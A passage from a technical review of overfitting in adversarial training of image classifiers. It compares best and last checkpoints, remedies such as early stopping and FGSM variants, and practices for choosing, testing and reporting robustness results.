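TRADES at its best checkpoint beats ordinary adversarial training at its final checkpoint by 6.4 points. When both are at their best checkpoints, ordinary adversarial training leads by 1.8 points, and when both are at their final checkpoints, TRADES leads by 0.8 points. Most of the 6.4-point gap therefore comes from comparing the methods at different stopping points.

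Rice and colleagues say that early stopping can match almost all recent gains over ordinary adversarial training. Their experiments don't fully support this claim, because they retrained only some of the methods and evaluated with PGD instead of a stronger ensemble of attacks such as AutoAttack.

They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network. Cutout hides a patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images. The last method in the table adds images that an ordinary classifier has labelled. For early stopping, the final figure is the test error of the checkpoint chosen using 1,000 held-out images.

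| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Additional images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The penalties, cutout and mixup did not prevent overfitting at mild settings and kept the network from learning enough at strong ones. Only the additional images clearly improved on early stopping, and only at selected epochs. In that run, the final error exceeded the lowest error mainly because of large fluctuations late in training, not steady worsening. Wider networks had lower robust error at both their best and final checkpoints, but the gap between those checkpoints remained.

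### Best and last checkpoints in recent work

The gap still affects comparisons. In *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy*, Mirsadeghi (2026) trained networks on the examples they were least certain about, those whose two most likely classes had the closest scores. He applied this selection to ordinary adversarial training, to TRADES and to MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

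| Training method | Best, without selection | Last, without selection | Best, with selection | Last, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 28.03% | 26.20% | 29.68% | 26.20% |
| MART | 28.68% | 25.75% | 29.90% | 26.70% |
| TRADES | 27.99% | 26.38% | 28.42% | 26.35% |

Mirsadeghi describes these figures as summary statistics, and they appear to be averages over two networks (ResNet-18 and WRN34-10) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet). This explains why they are so much lower than typical CIFAR-10 results. An average can also hide a large gap on one dataset if the gaps on the others are small.

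Selecting examples improved ordinary adversarial training by 1.65 points at the best checkpoint but not at all at the last. With TRADES, it produced a gain of 0.43 points at the best checkpoint and a loss of 0.03 at the last. MART was the only one of the three to keep most of the gain at the last checkpoint. Selecting examples therefore widened the gap between the best and last checkpoints in all three cases, and whether it looks useful depends heavily on which checkpoint one compares.

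A better optimiser doesn't remove the gap either. Muon, which changes the geometry of each weight update, speeds up the early and middle stages of adversarial training. But *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that several of its runs still became much less robust between their best and last checkpoints. In these tests, an image counted as correct only if the network withstood attacks in several norms.

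### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Multi-step attacks make adversarial training slow, so researchers often train against a single FGSM step instead. Robustness can then collapse much more suddenly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Its test accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.36% after epoch 20 to 0% after epoch 21.

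It can happen as follows:

1. At first, the loss is close to linear within the budget. The FGSM step finds nearly the worst perturbation, and training on it also makes the network more robust to PGD.
2. FGSM tests only one altered version of each image, usually at the edge of the budget. The network can lower its loss there by becoming robust throughout the budget, or by bending the loss surface so that the dangerous perturbations lie elsewhere.
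3. Once the surface has bent, the FGSM images no longer fool the network. Their loss is low, so training has little reason to correct the errors that remain nearby.
4. PGD, with its smaller steps, finds those errors.

For example, suppose that the logit of the correct class exceeds that of its rival by

$$m(t) = 1 - 8t(1-t),$$

where $t$ goes from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the edge of the budget in the direction of the FGSM step. The network is correct when $m$ is positive. At the clean image $m$ is 1 and falling, so FGSM moves in this direction. It jumps straight to the edge, where $m$ is 1 again, and the attack fails. A PGD attack with steps a quarter as long reaches $t = 0.25$, where $m = -0.5$, and has already succeeded. If every image behaved like this, the network would have the same accuracy under FGSM as on clean images, and none under PGD.

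To check whether the FGSM perturbations had become weaker, Li and colleagues applied the perturbations from each epoch to a separate network trained with ten-step PGD. The perturbations became more effective early in training, then fell to the level of random noise at epoch 21, just as robustness collapsed. This transfer test alone could not show that the perturbations had weakened, because the two networks might have become less alike. Together with the PGD result, however, it strongly suggests that FGSM had stopped finding the adversarial examples that still existed.

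Running PGD on a few training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, since these images are vulnerable too. This test does not detect robust overfitting, because the network keeps improving on attacked training images. The two problems can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained a network using FGSM with a step size of 10/255, it eventually showed catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented this, but robust error still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8%.

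*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse in robustness to a backdoor, in which a particular input pattern triggers a learned response. In its tests of simpler remedies, an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping unusually large weights helped only partly, since training could still collapse later.

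*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead emphasises how the weights move away from a robust region while the FGSM loss still looks normal. Its experiments saved the current weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches. The proposed safeguard returns the network to that average whenever robustness on validation images falls by more than a set amount. The study reports that the underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the safeguard and in none with it. It also reports that, on all three datasets tested, the method with the safeguard reached the highest AutoAttack accuracy its authors knew of for a fast training method.

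### Weak perturbations, hard examples and deeper layers

Li and colleagues argue that weak perturbations cause the late decline in multi-step training as well. They call this perturbation underfitting and measure it as

$$\mathcal{G} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{train}}, y),$$

where $\delta_{\text{train}}$ is the perturbation used in training. The weight updates lower the second loss, and one way to do so is to make the training attack less effective, which widens the gap. Nothing in ordinary adversarial training directly strengthens the attack in response.

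Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so they approximated it with a stronger attack. With FGSM training, the gap to ten-step PGD was small at first and jumped at epoch 21. With five-step PGD training, the gap to 20-step PGD grew throughout. They also point out that multi-step training loses less robustness than FGSM training. The robust accuracy of a network trained with ten-step PGD fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200.

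Their best evidence comes from changing the attack. FGSM+ makes the attack's starting point and step size adjustable, and training updates them to raise the loss while updating the weights to lower it. This prevented most of the collapse. A more elaborate version, APART, also perturbs the inputs to the network's intermediate blocks. It reached 49.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD and took 29 seconds per epoch, compared with 47.43% and 133 seconds for ten-step PGD training. But these networks trained for only 30 epochs, and the evaluation did not include AutoAttack.

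This explanation fits the evidence well for single-step training but is less convincing for multi-step training. The gap $\mathcal{G}$ compares cross-entropy losses, so it can widen simply because the logits grow, even if the stronger attack causes no additional errors. More importantly, Rice and colleagues used the same ten-step attack on training and test images and found that the error fell on the training images while it rose on the test images. Weak training perturbations alone do not explain this difference.

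In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (2022), Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet that classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images. Testing the network on both sets with a much stronger attack at several checkpoints would help to show whether the training perturbations had become too weak or the network had overfitted. Under the stronger attack, accuracy on the training images should also fall sharply in the first case but stay high in the second.

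An alternative explanation for robust overfitting is the difficulty of the training images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked images by their loss under attack, averaged over the whole of training. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training, robust overfitting appeared on the random images but not on the easiest ones. On the hardest images, overfitting was worse and training did not produce a useful robust network. Ordinary training on the hardest images, ranked in this case by their loss when unaltered, still gave reasonable clean accuracy.

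They also followed groups of easy and hard images while training on the full dataset. The loss on easy images fell first. Later, the loss on hard images fell faster, and robust test error rose at the same time. The later fall in loss on hard images is partly a result of how the images were ranked, because an image that the network fits late has a high average loss and so counts as hard. The experiment with separate subsets avoids this problem and shows that changing the data can remove the decline in robustness even when the training attack stays the same, which is difficult to explain by weak perturbations alone.

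Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. To fit such an image and all its permitted perturbations, a network may have to bend its decision boundary in a way that reduces its accuracy on nearby test images. Sensitivity estimates by Liu, Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, their upper bound on how much the output can change with the input was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. An upper bound can be loose, so the true difference may be much smaller.

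When the researchers added images in order of difficulty, more data improved robustness, but only with early stopping. Hard images are therefore still useful, and the problem seems to be fitting them too closely.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images on which ResNet-18 networks lose robustness during training with PGD or TRADES. These images withstood 20-step PGD at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of them correctly without an attack, so the networks had mainly lost the margin around them. The study attributes this loss to fitting noise in the training data. Because the images were chosen for having become vulnerable, some of the effect could also reflect ordinary changes between checkpoints. Counting the images that withstood the attack only at the last checkpoint would show how much.

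To find where in the network the changes happen, Cianfarani and colleagues compared each layer's features at every epoch with those at epoch 100, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. In the first two of the network's blocks, the features were already close to their final state after ten epochs. Those in later layers kept changing, especially after about epoch 30, when the loss on attacked validation images began to rise. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that overfitting mainly affects the deeper layers, but they say their results show correlation, not causation.

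This fits either explanation, since both weak perturbations and hard images could change the deeper layers. An experiment could test whether those changes cause the decline by freezing the deeper layers when validation loss starts to rise, continuing to train the others, and comparing the result with a run that freezes only the early layers.

The effect of the perturbation budget is also consistent with both overfitting and weak perturbations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger budgets and fairly slight at 2/255. Larger budgets make training images harder to fit, but they also make the worst perturbation harder to find in a few attack steps. The subset experiments and the divergence between training and test images are better evidence. They favour overfitting as the main cause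 in multi-step training, though weak perturbations could still contribute.

### Methods that reduce the gap

If fitting hard images too closely causes the decline, making their training targets easier should help. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing each label with a mixture of the true label and the network's past predictions for the attacked image. They used a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.17%, compared with 44.48% for the published version of the fast method, and the learning curves showed less overfitting.

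BETA-AT changes the attack's objective instead. Ordinary adversarial training uses cross-entropy both to find perturbations and to update the weights. BETA-AT uses a different objective to find perturbations, one that approximates classification error more closely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that BETA-AT performs similarly at its best and last checkpoints. PGD training, TRADES and MART perform about as well as BETA-AT at their best checkpoints, but clearly worse at their last. BETA-AT's main benefit is therefore that its robustness depends less on when training stops.

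*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), another thesis, proposes a single framework, DOM, for overfitting in ordinary, multi-step and single-step training. It still distinguishes robust overfitting, in which robustness declines gradually, from catastrophic overfitting, in which it falls abruptly to nearly 0%. If one remedy worked for both, that would not by itself prove that they have the same cause, since the same restriction on training could prevent two different failures.

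A small gap can also mean that training ended early. In one of Rice and colleagues' TRADES runs, a smaller network with a 100-epoch schedule showed no decline, probably because it had not yet converged. They also trained a network with FGSM for 50 epochs, raising the learning rate and then lowering it to zero. Its final robust error was 53.2%, close to the lowest error of 53.7% in a 200-epoch run. Robust overfitting returned when they trained for too many epochs.

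### Starting with ordinary training

Some of the adversarial epochs may be unnecessary. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on clean images for 20 epochs and then adversarially for 80, and compared them with networks trained adversarially for all 100. At the final checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the mixed schedule had higher clean accuracy (72.97% versus 70.16%) and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (36.21% versus 36.23%). It also took about 17% less time because the first 20 epochs required no attacks.

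After the switch, robustness rose quickly, often within five epochs. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training first gives the network useful features, which it can then adapt during adversarial training instead of learning everything from scratch. They also varied the length of the first phase and found that it matters.

| Share of ordinary epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
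|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.50% | 40.13% |
| 10% | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20% | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30% | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40% | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50% | 64.02% | 36.80% |
| 60% | 62.10% | 35.06% |

Up to 30% of the epochs could use ordinary training instead of adversarial training without reducing robustness. Beyond that, both clean accuracy and robustness declined, perhaps because too little time remained for adversarial training to adapt the network. The benefits varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 44.07% to 45.85%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 16.63% to 16.23%. On MNIST, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.74% to 46.49%.

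Skipping the attacks directly saves time, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Clean accuracy for plain adversarial training ranges from 67.5% to 70.2% across the study's comparisons on what appears to be the same dataset, so differences in set-up or random variation could change accuracy by about as much as the reported gain.

Comparing final checkpoints also doesn't show how the first phase helps. The mixed schedule had 20 fewer adversarial epochs, so it may have had less time for robust overfitting. Training for 80 adversarial epochs with no ordinary phase would test this, as would comparing each schedule's best checkpoint. If the mixed schedule still had higher clean accuracy and equal robustness, the ordinary phase itself would be the more likely cause.

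## How to choose and report a stopping point

Published advice on measuring robustness is mainly about making attacks strong enough. Little of it covers which checkpoint to evaluate, although that choice can change a result by several points.

### What evaluation guidance covers

Carlini has marked his 2018 recommendations as out of date and refers readers to the guide he wrote with colleagues in 2019. Neither includes advice on how long to train or which checkpoint to attack, but parts of the 2019 guide can be extended to these choices. Carlini and colleagues say that the purpose of an evaluation should determine its method. For example, testing whether a spam filter withstands attackers who can't see inside it requires a different method from measuring the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car. They also ask researchers to release the exact model they evaluated and to explain any result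 that contradicts earlier work.

Stopping too early can make a good defence look bad. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, ran its version of PGD adversarial training for 20 epochs, but it needed 83 to converge, according to *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019). DEEPSEC's results favoured a weaker form of adversarial training, contradicting earlier work. Its version also used a smaller network and included clean images in the loss, so the short training may explain only part of the error.

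*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) notes that ordinary and fast adversarial training both revisited ideas that others had tried and wrongly rejected. Its advice, however, is to try every possible attack strategy before claiming that a new defence is robust.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on neglected training settings. It compares the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Training lengths ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and only two methods stopped training early. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also varied between papers. When Pang and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet with the three most common values, robust accuracy changed a great deal, although clean accuracy hardly changed.

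| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

These figures come from each run's best checkpoint under PGD, so choosing the best checkpoint doesn't make up for a poor choice of other settings. Networks with smaller weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner, so a comparison at a fixed epoch could favour either setting, depending on the epoch. Pang and colleagues also tried cutting the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 instead of 100 and 105, before the networks with smaller weight decay overfitted. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with the largest weight decay but were still less robust.

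Benchmark rules address a different problem, which is that standard attacks can fail on some models that are not robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack at fixed budgets, therefore excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that run an optimisation for each prediction. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks defences against several types of attack, has similar restrictions.

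None of these restrictions concerns when training stops. A RobustBench entry lists the model's accuracy, architecture, publication, any extra training data and sometimes a note. That is enough information for someone who wants to use the model, but it is weaker evidence about the training method. In a 2021 snapshot of the leaderboard, additional attacks reduced the robust accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.06 percentage points from the AutoAttack figure. By comparison, the gap between the best and last checkpoints in Rice and colleagues' main experiment was about eight points.

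### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

In the steps below, "sourced" means that published guidance recommends the step or a published study used it. "Inferred" means that the step follows from evidence on how robustness changes during training, but no cited guide recommends it.

1. Decide what the result should describe. A claim about a released model requires an attack on that model, while a claim about a training method requires comparable checkpoints from every method. (Sourced for matching the evaluation to its purpose; inferred for checkpoints.)
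2. Train past the point where clean accuracy levels off, and save checkpoints at regular intervals, with extra ones around each learning-rate cut. Robustness can keep changing long after clean accuracy has settled. (Inferred.)
3. Choose a checkpoint on validation images, using a measure fixed in advance. For adversarial training, this can be accuracy under PGD. For ordinary training, state whether the measure is classification error or cross-entropy. (Sourced for PGD accuracy; inferred for the rest.)
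4. Run new white-box attacks on every checkpoint in the comparison. Check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate. (Sourced for the check; inferred for repeating it at each checkpoint.)
5. Report the chosen checkpoint, the last one and the curve between them, with clean and robust accuracy for each. Include the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the selection rule. (Sourced for reporting best and last results; inferred for the full list.)
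6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, applying the same selection rule to each run. (Sourced for repeating runs; inferred for selecting within each run.)
7. Release the weights of the checkpoints in the comparison, not only the best one. (Sourced for the evaluated model; inferred for the others.)

Comparing training lengths requires a separate run for each length, with its own learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from a long run doesn't show what a shorter run would have produced. If the first learning-rate cut comes at epoch 100, the network at epoch 90 has trained only at the high rate, whereas a run planned to last 90 epochs would normally have lowered the rate before the end.

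Attacking every checkpoint with a full ensemble can take too much compute. A reasonable compromise is to use PGD for the whole curve and a stronger attack for the chosen checkpoint, the last one and a few in between. The stronger attack is needed because PGD can miss differences in robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a method that ends the attack on each *training image* early, which some papers also call early stopping. In one setting, a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 46.0%.

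### Selection error

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images overstates robustness, even when all the checkpoints are equally good. If a network withstands an attack on half of 1,000 test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50% and that their measurement errors are independent. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint would therefore appear to have a robust accuracy of about 53%, three points too high.

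Real checkpoints from one run are similar and are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated. If any two of the 20 checkpoints have the same outcome on 90% of the images, the correlation is 0.8. The expected excess is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.8}$, which reduces it to about 1.3 points. With 10,000 test images instead of 1,000, it would be about 0.4 points.

The excess also grows with the number of candidates. In the independent case, it is about 1.8 points for the best of five checkpoints and 4.3 points for the best of 200. A method tested after every epoch would have an unfair advantage over one tested at only five checkpoints.

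Choosing a checkpoint on validation images and then testing it once on separate images removes this bias. The test score is the one to report, because the chosen checkpoint's validation score is still too high for the same reason. The chosen checkpoint may not be the best one, but the loss can be small. It was 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 held-out images.

When comparing two chosen checkpoints, A and B, it helps to count the images on which only one of them withstands the attack. If only A withstands it on 60 of 1,000 images and only B on 40, A leads by two points, with a standard error of about one point ($\sqrt{60+40}$ images out of 1,000). Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of images would give a standard error of about 2.2 points and make the lead look like noise.

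### Variation between training runs

Testing a network on more images makes its result more precise, but doesn't show how much the result would change if the network were retrained. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) measured this variation by training each model 100 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. The paper uses "robustness" to mean low variation between these runs, and does not measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

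The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small residual network and a small vision transformer. The range is the gap between the best and worst of the 100 runs.

| Epochs | ResNet20, mean | ResNet20, range | ViT-S-8, mean | ViT-S-8, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.9% | 11.0 points | 56.2% | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 88.2% | 2.2 points | 75.3% | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 90.2% | 1.5 points | 77.5% | 1.5 points |
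| 200 | 91.2% | 1.2 points | 78.2% | 1.3 points |

If results are roughly normal, the range of 100 runs is about five standard deviations, so ResNet20's clean accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points at epoch 10 and 0.24 points at epoch 200. The difference between single runs of two equally good methods would then have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points at epoch 10 and 0.33 points at epoch 200. Reaching the same precision at epoch 10 as at epoch 200 would take almost 90 times as many runs. The spread in robust accuracy could be larger or smaller.

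Longer training can make runs differ more. For Autoformer, a model that forecasts time series, the range of the average error across runs grew from 0.088 after one epoch to 0.269 after ten, and mean performance also got worse. Coakley and Gundersen found that variation was usually low at the epoch with the best mean performance, which suggests that early stopping gives fairly consistent results. They point out, however, that this assumes every run stops at the same epoch. In practice, early stopping can end each run at a different epoch, so a report should give the spread across runs after selecting the stopping epoch separately for each run.

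In five runs of TRADES, Pang and colleagues measured a mean robust accuracy of 53.94% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Neighbouring entries in their ranking of six models at this budget differ by 0.09 to 0.58 points, so a different seed could reverse the closest pair. Five more runs at an almost identical budget had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, which suggests that an estimate of spread from only five runs is rough.

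Randomness in the attack adds further variation. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs could easily differ by ten points even if the models were identical. Repeating the attack on fixed weights separates this variation from the variation between training runs.

### Planting adversarial examples to test an attack

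Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a test that helps to tell a robust network from a weak attack. They modify the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget around the image, and others exactly at its edge.
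2. Compute the features of all these points with the original network, leaving out its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that assigns the original image and the inner points to one class and the edge points to another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new two-class network, starting from the original image. Each edge point is a valid adversarial example, so a strong enough attack should succeed.
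5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to see how often chance alone succeeds.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. A high score is weak evidence that the attack is strong if random search scores almost as high. The test gets easier with more edge points and harder with more inner points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack's score with random search's.

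The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. In one case the attack scored only 0.04. The evaluation code had let the batch-normalisation statistics, which the network uses to rescale its features, change during the attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%. Anyone who loads a series of checkpoints could make the same mistake by leaving the network in training mode.

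The test can also miss errors. One flawed evaluation passed even though its attack pushed images away from the class the network predicted instead of their true class. On a misclassified image, this can correct the network's mistake and inflate its robust accuracy. The planted test cannot detect the error because the new two-class network classifies every original image correctly. This weakness matters most for underfitted models, because the error affects 40 images in 100 at 60% clean accuracy, compared with five at 95%.

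An attack that passes the test may therefore still be too weak. Four improved attacks broke their defences despite scoring below the pass mark, so an attack that fails the test can still be useful.

The test by Zimmermann and colleagues keeps the original features and rescales the new last layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones. Both the features and the range of the logits change during training, so an attack that passes the test at an early checkpoint could fail it at a late one. This is a good reason to repeat the test at each checkpoint in an important comparison. The recommendation is an inference, because their experiments compared attacks on published defences, not on successive checkpoints.

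### Which checkpoint to use for each purpose

The best choice depends on whether the evaluation is about an attack, a defence, a surrogate or a detector.

| Purpose | Checkpoint to use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an attack on ordinary models | The one with the lowest clean validation error, plus a much later one | Inferred |
| Testing a defence | The one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, plus the last one | Sourced |
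| Choosing a surrogate | The one whose examples transfer best to separate validation models | Sourced |
| Testing a detector | The classifier checkpoint intended for use, plus others if the claim is general | Inferred |

Testing an attack on a much later checkpoint helps show whether large logits weaken it. If a new attack beats an old one only at that checkpoint, it may just be better at handling large logits. That is useful, but it is different from finding adversarial examples that the old attack would miss on any network. A fair comparison gives both attacks the same images, the same budget and enough steps to converge.

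A new defence's baseline should get the same training effort and number of candidate checkpoints as the defence itself. When Pang and colleagues changed only the weight decay of TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.5% to 53.8%, which put the older method back at the top of their comparison of models trained without extra data. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the defence may have adapted to it. If training and selection both use PGD, the final test should include a different attack.

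Adversarial examples made on undertrained surrogates often transfer better, but it is important to choose the epoch without using the target models that appear in the final results. The epoch's position relative to the last learning-rate cut is more informative than its number alone.

A detector that uses the classifier's features needs refitting and a new threshold at every classifier checkpoint. Testing the old detector on a new checkpoint measures how quickly a detector becomes outdated when someone updates the classifier, which is a separate question.

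The threshold should stay the same for every attack. In an unfinished draft of his DEEPSEC critique, Carlini objects that the platform adjusted its detectors' thresholds for each attack, although a real defender wouldn't know which attack was coming. The false positive rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, which made the detection rates impossible to compare. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting a curve over many thresholds to show how rejecting more inputs affects accuracy on clean data. With one such curve per classifier checkpoint, readers could tell a change in the detector's ability from a badly placed threshold.

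The planted-example test has two versions for detectors. In the regular version, the detector does not flag the edge points, so the attack has to change the classification and stay undetected. In the inverted version, the attack has to find a point that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one version by luck but should fail the other.

For one published detector, the original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then built an attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%. Refitting the detector changes which points it flags, so both tests would need new edge points at each classifier checkpoint.

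### When to study an underfitted model on purpose

An underfitted model is the right model to evaluate when the question is about early training. It can also be the only practical choice in a search over hundreds of architectures, although their ranking may reverse with longer training. Some developers also release models they could not afford to train fully. An evaluation of such a model should attack the released weights, even if further training would change the result.

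Researchers can compare underfitted models after the same number of weight updates or at the same clean accuracy. Matching updates shows what each method achieves with the same amount of training. Matching clean accuracy helps to show whether one method is more robust for reasons other than making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose method A reaches 70% clean accuracy after 10 epochs and method B reaches it after 25. Comparing both at epoch 10 tests how quickly they become useful, while comparing A at epoch 10 with B at epoch 25 tests their robustness at equal clean accuracy. Neither comparison predicts which method will be more robust after full training.

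The set of attacked images also needs care. DEEPSEC tested defences only on adversarial examples that had fooled an undefended model, and this set differed between attacks. Against a PGD-trained network, one single-step attack succeeded on 39% of its examples, while its stronger, iterated version succeeded on 16.3%. Carlini points out that the first percentage was measured on 134 of the 1,000 images and the second on all 1,000. The weaker attack therefore fooled the network on about 52 images and the stronger one on 163.

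The same distortion can arise between checkpoints. It becomes visible when a paper reports both robust accuracy on all test images and the attack success rate on images that every checkpoint classifies correctly. If results vary between seeds as much as ResNet20's did at epoch 10, the difference in clean accuracy between two methods would still have a standard error of about 1.4 points with five runs per method. A claim about a smaller difference at that stage would need more runs.
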